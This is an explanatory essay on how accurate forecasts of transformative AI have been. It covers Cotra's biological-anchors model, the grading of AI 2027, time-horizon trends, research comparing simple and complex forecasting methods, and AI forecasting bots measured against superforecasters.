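The definitions differ, so small gaps between forecasts mean little. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, the model will have been somewhat more accurate than the fifteen-minute surveys and much less accurate than the AGI researchers' public remarks. That wouldn't show that the AGI researchers understood the subject better, because people have been predicting since the 1950s that AI would arrive in about 20 years.

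In the two years after publishing her model, and before ChatGPT came out, Cotra moved her median estimate earlier by 12 years. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversations rather than to events. So even the person who built the model did not get a very stable forecast from it.

### Does the arithmetic hide a guess?

Dan Luu thought that models like Cotra's made guesses look more reliable than they were. He pointed out that the model's probability of transformative AI depended heavily on how much cheaper computing became after 2025. The probability was 34% with no further improvement and 88% with unlimited free computing. The model's assumption fell between these extremes, and the person who chose it was not an expert on computer chips. Luu argued that someone who simply guessed 80% would at least be honest about the uncertainty, while the same figure from a model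 looks as if it rests on evidence.

Luu was right that one input could dominate the result, but he objected to a different input from the one that failed. The price of computing has so far followed Cotra's assumption fairly closely. Luu's objection concerned the years after 2025, so it may still prove correct. Even so, a critic who rejected the model over its hardware assumption would not have learned that its dates were too late.

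Yudkowsky (2021) objected to the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The essay includes an imaginary conversation that begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that AI would match people in about 2010. Yudkowsky thought it was predictable that someone would eventually build AGI, but that people almost never get the timing of a new invention right until it is about two years away, and often not even then. He thought the amount of computing a brain does is very weak evidence of when engineers will work out how to build a mind. Separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

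The disagreement is partly about how errors combine. If someone estimates a quantity by multiplying five guesses, each too high or too low by a factor of two, some of the errors cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about 2^√5, or 4.7, which is good for a rough estimate. But if one of the guesses is wrong by a factor of a million, careful work on the other four won't help. Cotra's method works only if every input is roughly right, and Yudkowsky thought the biological inputs had no reliable connection to the answer.

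Alexander defended the anchors by arguing that the extreme ones cancel out. Removing everything except a version of the human-brain anchor hardly changes the date, but this isn't very reassuring, because a forecaster who includes a meaningless number should also worry about how the other numbers were chosen.

Yudkowsky's judgement that the dates were too late looks right so far, and he reached it without a long report. But he declined to give his own dates, so nobody can say how close he was.

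Some readers of Alexander's review suspected that social pressure had largely settled the answer in advance. They thought that if Cotra had found faster progress in algorithms, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander doubted this because Cotra had used the only suitable study available. One reader replied that her 2022 revision listed about five reasons for earlier dates, and none was simply that algorithms were improving faster. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date in 2020. The argument is hard to settle because it depends on what she would have done with different data.

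The best defence of elaborate models is that other people can find and correct the mistakes in them. Crox could compare each input in Cotra's model with what had happened since, but would have had nothing to check if Cotra had merely said "around 2052".

Correcting a model can require new guesses, though. One version of Tom Davidson's model originally gave 2040 as the date for a fully automated economy. Replacing its growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements moves the date to late 2034. Also assuming that the AI of 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research work moves it to late 2028. The second change shifts the date about as much as the first, but the 2.5% is a judgement based on suggestive evidence, and 1% or 10% would also have been reasonable.

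### AI 2027 and its grades

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a story about the next few years backed by several quantitative forecasts. In the story, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. They pass the human level in the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that the scenario was closer to the fastest fifth of the futures the team considered plausible, and that 2027 was not their median.

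One of the team's forecasts used METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The team estimated when this would be long enough for AI to do AI research by itself, and put that threshold between one month and ten years of human work.

Suppose AI can complete 15-minute tasks today and the threshold is a working year, about 2,050 hours. The horizon has to double 13 times. If the first doubling takes six months, the date depends on whether later doublings get quicker or slower:

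| Each doubling takes | Years until AI can do a year's work |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 3.7 |
| The same time | 6.5 |
| 10% more time than the one before | 12.3 |

These three paths are almost indistinguishable over the first two or three doublings, so the forecaster has to choose between them largely by judgement. That choice changes the forecast date by more than eight years.

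In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They expressed each result as a pace, so something that took twice as long as predicted was moving at half the predicted pace. The quantitative measures overall were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026, after more data arrived, they raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

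The 65% came from averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75% in February, with a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought averaging this way gave a worse indicator, and they deserve credit for choosing the less flattering figure.

The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the team's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, because the published curve contained an error. A complicated forecast leaves more room for mistakes, and readers may take a graph more seriously than an informal guess.

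A few of the scenario's predictions can be compared with the informal survey about 2025 that Epoch AI analysed. Both forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The scenario predicted a best score of 85% by the middle of the year, and the actual best was 74.5%. Survey respondents expected 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. The scenario was much more accurate on revenue. It predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion, while survey respondents underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. This doesn't show that the extra work made the difference, because the scenario came out later than the survey and the comparison covers only two subjects.

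The scenario depends most on AI speeding up AI research, but the authors estimated that the gain as of February was only about 17% of what they had predicted. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's jump from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing and staff.

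### Curves drawn by hand

In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight asked how much the mathematics contributed to the time-horizon forecast. Models and intuitive forecasts both need made-up numbers. People distrust intuitive forecasts for this reason, but a model's equations make its numbers harder to argue with.

The alternative is to plot the past data and draw possible future curves by hand. Dynomight drew 50 curves that seemed plausible and treated them as equally likely. Some continued the recent acceleration, and others flattened out as companies stopped increasing their spending. The share of curves above a threshold in a given year is the probability that AI has reached that threshold.

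| Length of task at 80% success | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Curves that reach it by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2028.7 | 2032.3 | 2039.3 | 94% |
| One year | 2029.5 | 2034.8 | 2041.4 | 88% |
| Ten years | 2029.2 | 2037.7 | 2045.0 | 54% |

Only 54% of the curves reach the threshold by 2050, so the percentiles in the last row must leave out the curves that never reach it. With every curve included, the median for ten-year tasks is later than 2045, not 2037, so even this simple method can mislead someone who reads only one column.

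For these dates to be right, progress would have to slow down. AI reached a horizon of three hours in April 2026. If the horizon doubled every six months, it would reach a working month in early 2029, about three years before dynomight's median.

Dynomight thinks a model is worth building when the forecaster understands the rules that govern a system but the resulting behaviour is too complicated to work out in one's head. Climate forecasts meet both conditions, because physicists understand how clouds, oceans and ice affect one another, but nobody can add up all the interactions without a computer. A forecast of how many countries will have nuclear weapons in 2105 fails the first condition, because a reliable simulation would have to include most of world politics. Dynomight would rather trust a talented forecaster who starts from the fact that nine countries acquired the weapons in about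 80 years.

The time-horizon forecast in AI 2027 fails the second condition. It had no separate variables for money, computing and algorithms, and amounted to predicting how quickly one line on a graph would rise. Drawing that line by hand would lose little and would let everyone see the assumptions. Dynomight points out that this doesn't weaken the case for early AGI. A flaw in the equations is no reason to expect the line to stop rising.

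The argument is weaker against models with a feedback loop. If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, small differences in the loop's strength compound over time. People are bad at estimating that intuitively, so a model of the loop meets dynomight's second condition. But it doesn't meet the first, because nobody understands the loop as well as physicists understand the atmosphere.

### Simple methods against complex ones

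Forecasting researchers have compared simple and complex methods on many other subjects. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (unrelated to Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI predictions) reviewed the evidence in *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015). They called a method simple if the forecast's users could easily understand it. They found 97 comparisons in 32 papers. None of the papers favoured complex methods on balance. In the 25 papers that allowed a numerical comparison, complex methods had 27% larger errors on average. The success of one-line formulas in forecasting energy costs fits this pattern.

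The result applies only partly to AI timelines. Transformative AI will arrive once, so forecasting methods can't be tested on earlier arrivals. A simple trend also can't include a feedback loop that has barely started to affect the data. On the other hand, complex methods fail partly because they overfit, meaning that a model with many adjustable numbers matches chance variation in the past data. Overfitting is more likely when data are scarce, as they are here.

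METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) applies this concern to the AI Futures Project's newer model, which has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's alternative. One parameter in the larger model controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder. Changing it alone could move the arrival of fully automated programming from 2028 to 2049. The same choice accounts for the difference between 3.7 and 12.3 years in the example above.

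The builders of the larger model also used their own judgement to adjust its output for the published forecast. Early in 2026, Eli Lifland's forecast for automated programming was about a year and a half later than the model's, because of factors the model left out. His forecast for AI that can outdo experts at nearly everything was a year and a half earlier than the model's.

### The speed-up the model did not expect

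The team regularly revises its forecasts, and the dates have moved both earlier and later. An "Automated Coder" is an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human programmers. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is one it would choose to keep over its whole research staff.

| When | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2035 |
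| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The whole team | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the spring change, and Lifland moved his date by a similar amount. In August, AI Futures Project said its timelines were only slightly shorter and that it was more confident in them because the modelling had improved.

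Three months later the team changed its mind. On November 5, METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive one, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The new estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of AI 2027, though in February this had been the measure furthest behind.

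Even a good forecaster can see an outcome they gave a 4% chance. But the feedback loop was the main reason for building such a detailed model, and the forecast looked only three months ahead. The team thinks the model was wrong but hasn't settled on why.

The team then put several rough methods beside the elaborate one:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Straight line through AI's recent gains in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
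| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential curve through staff's reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| The full model, keeping only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The rough methods give later dates than the full model, largely because they don't allow for AI speeding up progress any further. Most of them draw on the same few months of evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The full model's date comes from simulated futures that the team considered very unlikely in August. When the team also required those futures to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later.

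Lifland's own median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought people were correcting forecasts they had been slow to update, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for months.

The evidence behind the revision is hard to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR says the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and a figure near the bottom of that range would be much less at odds with the August model. Cotra, who now works at METR, says some of the evidence "naively implies"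 extreme superintelligence within a year, but she wants far more and better evidence.

Figures from other companies suggest slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or extending METR's trend would imply. Real work is messier than tests a computer can mark. The comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published similar figures, so AI might be speeding up research at one company more than at the others.

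The team's forecast for 2027 can be checked much sooner than Cotra's median, but the team assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If companies or governments do, and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

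## Does more effort make a forecast more accurate?

More effort usually makes a forecast more accurate, at least on questions that resolve within about a year. The gains have mostly been modest, though, and some kinds of effort have made forecasts worse. The average of many quick guesses can also be more accurate than one careful forecast. In 2026, AI systems began producing in minutes the kind of researched forecast that can take a team of people a week.

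### When fifty quick guesses beat one careful forecast

Suppose *n* people each guess the year a technology will arrive. Their guesses share a bias of *b* years, perhaps because people in their field are usually too optimistic. Each person also makes other errors, with a standard deviation of *s* years, and *r* is the correlation between any two people's other errors. The expected squared error of the average guess is

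*b*² + *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Averaging cancels individual mistakes but doesn't reduce shared bias. As the number of people *n* grows, (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks towards zero, but the *r* before it stays the same. If everyone overestimates how fast factories can make a vital component, asking another thousand people won't correct that error.

Suppose the quick guesses have a bias of 5 years and a standard deviation of 12 years, while a careful forecaster has the same bias but has reduced the standard deviation to 8 years through research. The typical error below is the square root of the expected squared error.

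| Forecast | Correlation between errors | Typical error in years |
|---|---|---|
| One quick guess | – | 13.0 |
| Average of 10 quick guesses | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Average of 50 quick guesses | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| Average of 50 quick guesses | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| One careful forecast | – | 9.4 |

If the errors of the quick guesses have a correlation of 0.3, the average of five guesses is as accurate as the careful forecast, and adding 45 more reduces the average's typical error by only one year. At a correlation of 0.6, the average is less accurate than the careful forecast no matter how many guesses it includes. The average of fifty guesses is as accurate as the careful forecast at a correlation of about 0.43.

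AI timelines probably resemble the case with a correlation of 0.6. Forecasters read the same papers, try the same chatbots and extend the same trends, and most of them have underestimated AI's test scores since 2021. In summer 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Overall, the persuasion tournament's medians were much more accurate than its individual forecasts, but taking the median can't correct an error that nearly every forecaster makes.

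Nobody can measure the correlation directly, because AI progress happens only once. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasting researchers disagree about what went wrong. Some think the underestimates from 2022 to 2026 were one large shared mistake that won't necessarily happen again. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from how often similar things happened in the past and adjusting a little, works badly for AI. They think reasoning from one big idea, such as the steady gains from training larger models, may work better for AI, although it usually works worse. If the second group is right, the error is a lasting bias, and forecasters should move their dates earlier.

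Careful work helps most when it removes a shared bias. If the bias is 15 years instead of 5, the average of fifty quick guesses with a correlation of 0.6 has a typical error of 17.7 years, and the careful forecast is hardly better at 17.0. But if the careful forecaster finds the shared mistake and cuts the bias to 5 years, the error falls to 9.4 years.

### What subject knowledge adds

Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compared 284 experts' forecasts inside and outside their own fields. The experts did much better than undergraduates who had read short briefings. But specialists struggled to beat either well-informed people from other fields or simple rules that predicted leaders, policies and economies would keep changing at past rates.

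Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes the specialists Tetlock studied as "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject this popular reading in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They maintain that the experts did better than chance, but that specialist knowledge added little for someone who already followed world affairs.

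The 2024 paper scores forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years he asked how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons and to have carried out at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. He chose subjects that change slowly, but not so slowly that "no change" would always be right. The 25-year period for the 1997 forecasts ended in 2022.

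Specialists made more accurate forecasts than generalists about nuclear weapons, but not about borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage over shorter periods. This may be because a nuclear programme has known technical requirements, such as enriched uranium, while a sudden political crisis can move a border. If so, expertise should help most with the engineering questions in a technology forecast.

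This study is especially useful for separating the effect of knowledge from that of time. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that a rushed schedule left the forecasters little chance to deliberate, so the experts' advantage on nuclear weapons came from what they already knew. But the evidence is thin. The samples were small, and anyone with postgraduate education in the subject who considered it central to their professional identity counted as an expert. The result was also sensitive to a few events. The experts' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war.

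The paper also describes a mistake that a minute's arithmetic can prevent. If the chance of an event in one period is *f*, and the periods are independent, its chance over *T* periods is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A forecaster who sees a 10% chance in every five-year period should give 41% for 25 years. Someone who adds the chances will say 50%, and someone who gives little thought to the longer period may still say 10%. People usually underestimate how quickly such risks accumulate. That might partly explain why AI researchers gave later dates when Grace's survey asked for probabilities by fixed years.

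### What time, training and updating add

Between 2011 and 2015 Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events, mostly less than a year ahead. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters spent more time deliberating and updated their forecasts more. They also scored higher on intelligence tests, knew more about politics and thought more open-mindedly. Neither intelligence nor deliberation time explained most of the differences in accuracy.

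These correlations don't show that thinking for longer made the forecasts better, because people who spend an extra hour on a question probably also care more about it and know more to begin with.

Similarly, someone who returns to a six-month question after four months will usually make a better forecast, but much of the improvement comes from waiting. They have seen four months of news and have only two months left to predict. A forecaster who revises a date for transformative AI every month will gain little in months when no relevant evidence arrives.

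The project's training offers stronger evidence, because the organisers chose at random who received it. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that a course lasting under an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. The course taught people, among other things, to look for comparable past cases and to average different estimates.

Superforecasters had a much larger advantage than this. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Mellers and her colleagues found superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. But superforecasters had more talent, worked in teams with other good forecasters and tried harder, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of effort either.

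AI systems allow a cleaner test of thinking time, because the same model can answer the same questions with more or less reasoning. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models, each in a standard version and a version that reasoned for longer. The longer-reasoning version scored higher for all eight models. If extra reasoning made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 256. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points per question above the average of these forecasters with extra reasoning, and 4.6 points above it in its standard version.

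The eight comparisons are not fully independent, since all the models answered the same questions. Those questions also resolved within about five months. Still, knowledge and skill were the same within each pair, so this is some of the best evidence that spending more time on a forecast makes it more accurate.

Each extra hour spent on a forecast probably improves it less than the one before. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on box-office revenue. For sports, adding the teams' win-loss records to a model based only on which team was at home improved its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The market added another 0.4 points, so all the traders' research helped about half as much as the win-loss records did. Sports may be an extreme case, because leagues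 deliberately keep teams evenly matched.

### When giving reasons makes predictions worse

Writing out reasons, as most careful forecasters do, can make a forecast less accurate. In *Effects of reasons analysis on the accuracy of predicting basketball games*, Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to predict games in the 1995 American college tournament. Half of them first analysed and listed their reasons. That half picked fewer winners than the other half, and their predicted winning margins were further off. A likely explanation is that people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words and then give those too much weight.

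Tetlock found a different problem when he asked experts to imagine in detail how Canada might hold together or break up. Each story seemed more likely as they filled it in, and their probabilities for outcomes that couldn't happen together added up to more than 100%. The experts who were most open to competing ideas, and who normally forecast best, were the most affected.

A team that spends months writing a scenario about superintelligence in 2027 faces the same danger, and so do its readers. Writing an equally detailed scenario in which progress stalls may only make both outcomes seem likelier, so the forecaster also has to check that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 100%.

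Effort seems more useful when it goes into looking for reasons a forecast might be wrong. In *Reasons for confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people answer general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were. People's confidence became more realistic when they wrote down why an answer might be wrong, but not when they wrote down why it might be right. Unlike forecasts, these questions had known answers, but the study suggests that forecasters gain more from looking for objections to a date they have already chosen than from spending the same time strengthening the case for it.

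### When can a forecaster trust intuition?

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied people such as firefighters, whose intuitions were often very good. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting a quick judgement. The environment must be regular enough that the same signs are usually followed by the same results, and the person must have had plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback.

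A fire commander who senses that a floor is about to collapse has seen many fires and learned within minutes whether earlier hunches were right. A chess master has the same advantages. Stock pickers also get plenty of feedback, but they can learn little from it because prices are so irregular.

People who forecast when a transformative technology will arrive get almost no prompt feedback. A researcher who predicts human-level AI in 2045 may have retired before anyone can check. Forecasters also have few regular patterns to learn from. The cost of solar panels has followed a steady trend, but human-level AI will arrive only once, and earlier inventions are imperfect guides to it.

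AI researchers learn within days or weeks whether a new training method works, so their hunches about the next experiment may be excellent. But Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals can have skill at some parts of their work and none at others, and may not notice where their skill ends. A researcher can feel as sure about when every job will be automated as about next month's experiment, but have good grounds for confidence only about the experiment.

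Luu put Yegge's quick predictions about the software industry down to subject knowledge. They fall somewhere in between, because Yegge had watched many software products succeed or fail. Forecasters of AI test scores now get useful feedback within months too, and Todd used it to correct two mistakes. This feedback could eventually give people good intuitions about the next year of AI progress, though not necessarily about the next twenty years.

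### Do careful reports give up accuracy to look respectable?

Karnofsky expected the extra care behind forecasts of transformative AI to make them more credible than the science-fiction writers' guesses. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that these forecasts would be somewhat less accurate. He thought people who write such reports want to look respectable as well as to be right, and that this reduces accuracy more than the extra time and averaging improve it. He expected forecasts by consulting firms and think tanks to have the same problem.

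One of the Arb researchers asked for examples and disagreed about the size of the effect. He thought Open Philanthropy's stranger work was about as unconventional as Asimov's, so its writers could not be very worried about respectability. He added that the novelists were also strongly biased, because they wrote to entertain, and that Heinlein in particular couldn't admit a mistake.

Wentworth answered by citing an Open Philanthropy report on the risks of nanotechnology. The report began with the United States government's official definition of nanotechnology, but he thought its reasoning relied on a looser, intuitive idea. Someone who meant to use the official definition could replace the word with a made-up one and see whether the argument still worked. He also objected that the discussion of whether atomically precise manufacturing was possible mostly summarised two reports by official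 scientific bodies, which he thought had been written with academic politics in mind.

Both examples show how a writer might choose authority over clear thinking, but Wentworth didn't identify a prediction that went wrong as a result, and he said he wasn't trying to prove how large the effect was. Definitions are also useful, because nobody can score a forecast of "nanotechnology" without one. A forecaster can reason from a loose group of examples and still finish with a precise question.

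Energy experts' fear of ridicule is some evidence of the pressure he describes. In AI the pressure sometimes goes the other way, since people who volunteered dates in public gave earlier ones, on average, than similar people did in surveys. A direct test would be to get a private, anonymous forecast from report writers before they published, then score both the private and published forecasts. The difference would show how much accuracy the writers had given up, if any.

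### What the public and superforecasters scored on the same questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which compares people with AI systems, began by directly comparing quick and careful human forecasts. Members of the public and superforecasters answered questions from the same set of 200, on subjects such as conflict, the economy and share prices.

| | Public | Superforecasters |
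|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 39 |
| Time for 20 questions | One hour | Nine days |
| Average answers per question | 49 | 8 |
| Discussion | None | In the second half |
| Brier score of the median | 0.121 | 0.096 |

Members of the public had about three minutes for each question, including time to write a reason. Their median was clearly less accurate than the eight careful answers. Pooling 49 answers should have removed most of their individual mistakes, so the errors they shared were evidently large enough to outweigh that advantage.

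The public's quick forecasts were still useful, though. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the public's median improved on that score by 84% as much as the superforecasters did. It was also closer to the truth than the superforecasters' median on 22% of the questions. The 84% figure somewhat overstates how well the public did, because the 50% baseline is easy to beat.

Karger and colleagues can't tell how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from having nine days, because the superforecasters also had outstanding records and could read one another's arguments. Finding out would require giving half the superforecasters an hour and the other half nine days, and doing the same with the public. All the results were also for forecasts looking 180 days ahead or less.

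### AI has made researched forecasts cheap

Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week to produce a forecast, according to Hindustan Times. FutureSearch, one of several new companies selling AI forecasts, charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. A forecaster who works with Preseen, another of these companies, estimates in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI can do a week of his research and analysis in half an hour.

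These systems follow much the same steps as a careful person. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final number. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the results of this system, and of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median.

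Harford reports that by October the best AI systems scored 68.8 on ForecastBench's index, compared with 68.9 for superforecasters and 62.8 for ordinary people. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always said 50% would score 50. Someone would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't, so both the superforecasters and the AI systems are far from perfect.

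If the July result holds up, AI matched top forecasters about as soon as the boldest forecasts had suggested. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* noted that Tyler Cowen expected this within one to two years. The institute extended the existing trend and got November 2026, four months after the July result. The early end of Cowen's range was about as close.

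Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving its best human forecasters, called Pros, and AI bots the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, the Pros had three days for each question and the bots had an hour and a half. Metaculus compares the median or average forecast of ten Pros with that of the ten best bots. If an event happens, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the Pros' probability.

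| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Equivalent bot forecast where the Pros said 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The 2026 differences are too small to show that the Pros were really better. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in the summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), down from nine in the spring.

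Adding bots to a team did not help much. In the spring, teams improved little beyond two bots and got worse beyond about ten. In the summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The error formula applies when every guess is equally good, but the bots ranked below the top ten were worse. Many bots also use the same few language models, so they probably share many errors.

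More work by the developers didn't guarantee a win either. In September 2026, an AI won for the first time in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Hindustan Times reports that its developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

### Have AI systems really caught up?

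Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different ForecastBench questions, and that objection still applies. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026. Until those are scored, the Metaculus results are better evidence than ForecastBench that the best bots have nearly caught up with very good human forecasters.

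Another problem, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), is that an AI system could score very well on some ForecastBench questions without any forecasting skill, by copying a number it is given. These questions make up about half of a system's score. Each already has a price on a prediction market or a crowd forecast on another platform, and the organisers supply that figure. By August 11, 442 of the 527 forecasters had done worse than the figure, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so.

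The comparison may put AI at a disadvantage. A reader pointed out in 2025 that ForecastBench compared a single model with the median of several superforecasters, and a median is usually more accurate than the individual forecasts. This matters less for the best systems in 2026, which combine several models.

### Does this carry over to long horizons?

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an advantage over AI when forecasting years ahead. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this. Since 2024, ForecastBench has collected forecasts with horizons of up to ten years, and the first of the ten-year forecasts can be scored in 2034.

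AI forecasters readily answer long-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system how likely the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States was to halve by 2040. The system read 16 websites within two minutes and answered 7% after five. It cited the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, decades of failed vaccines and the difficulty of persuading people to use a nasal spray every day for a mild illness.

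The research seems sensible, but the system added that halving the rate would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". Its answer therefore depends on a forecast of transformative AI, and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress along with everyone else. The forecasting researchers whom Astral Codex Ten consulted said that asking a system to assume faster progress doesn't solve this, because the system just raises its estimates for every question about AI without working out what would follow.

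Researchers could test long-range forecasting skill without waiting decades by having an AI forecast recent events that its training data doesn't cover. Telling an existing model to ignore later information doesn't work well, so they would have to train one only on old text. A model trained on no text from after 1990, for example, could forecast the spread of mobile phones and the cost of solar power, and researchers could score its answers the same day. They could also give it a minute for some questions and several hours for others, to see whether extra thought still improves accuracy when the horizon is 30 years.

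## When is a rough forecast good enough to act on?

A forecast can be too rough to name the right decade and still be good enough to act on. A family that sees a one-in-ten chance of a flood can decide to buy insurance without knowing the month. Whether a rough forecast is good enough depends on how much preparing costs, how much it would save, and whether a better forecast would change the decision.

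### Karnofsky's argument from a mediocre record

Karnofsky's case for taking forecasts of transformative AI seriously has four steps:

1. Science-fiction writers who put hardly any effort into their predictions still got between a third and a half of them right.
2. People forecasting transformative AI have worked harder, so their forecasts are probably at least as good.
3. There is therefore a substantial chance that transformative AI will arrive this century.
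4. The consequences would be so large that a substantial chance justifies paying much more attention to it.

Karnofsky thought that even someone unsure whether the AI forecasts were as good as Asimov's or as bad as Heinlein's should take them seriously. Asimov was right on 48% of his difficult predictions and Heinlein on 6%, so a reader who considers the two cases equally likely would expect an accuracy of 27%.

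Luu objected that lenient scoring had inflated the writers' hit rates. This matters much more for expensive measures than for cheap ones. Suppose preparing costs $1 billion and avoids a $20 billion loss if the technology arrives. Preparing then pays on average if the chance of arrival is above 1/20, or 5%. Stricter scoring that cut the 27% to 15% wouldn't change the decision, but cutting it to 3%, Luu's figure for Kaku, would. If preparing costs $5 billion, the chance has to be above 25%, so even slightly stricter scoring could reverse the decision.

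### Do hit rates carry over to more dramatic predictions?

One reader of Karnofsky's article raised the bigger problem that his forecasts seemed far wilder than anything in the three writers' scored predictions. Karnofsky was forecasting AI that could do science much better and faster than people, and perhaps digital copies of human minds.

Arb's difficulty ratings don't resolve this objection, because they don't measure how much the world would change if a prediction came true. Asimov's prediction that people would read documents on a phone screen was rated difficult, but it was about a gadget. Most of Heinlein's grand claims about space travel and most of Kurzweil's revolutionary predictions failed.

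In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky tried to work out what people mean when they call a forecast too wild. He thought they usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes the forecast look very unlikely. If a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, for example, the obvious reply is that almost no start-up becomes the next Google. That comparison gives a starting probability, and the founder then needs evidence that her company is different.

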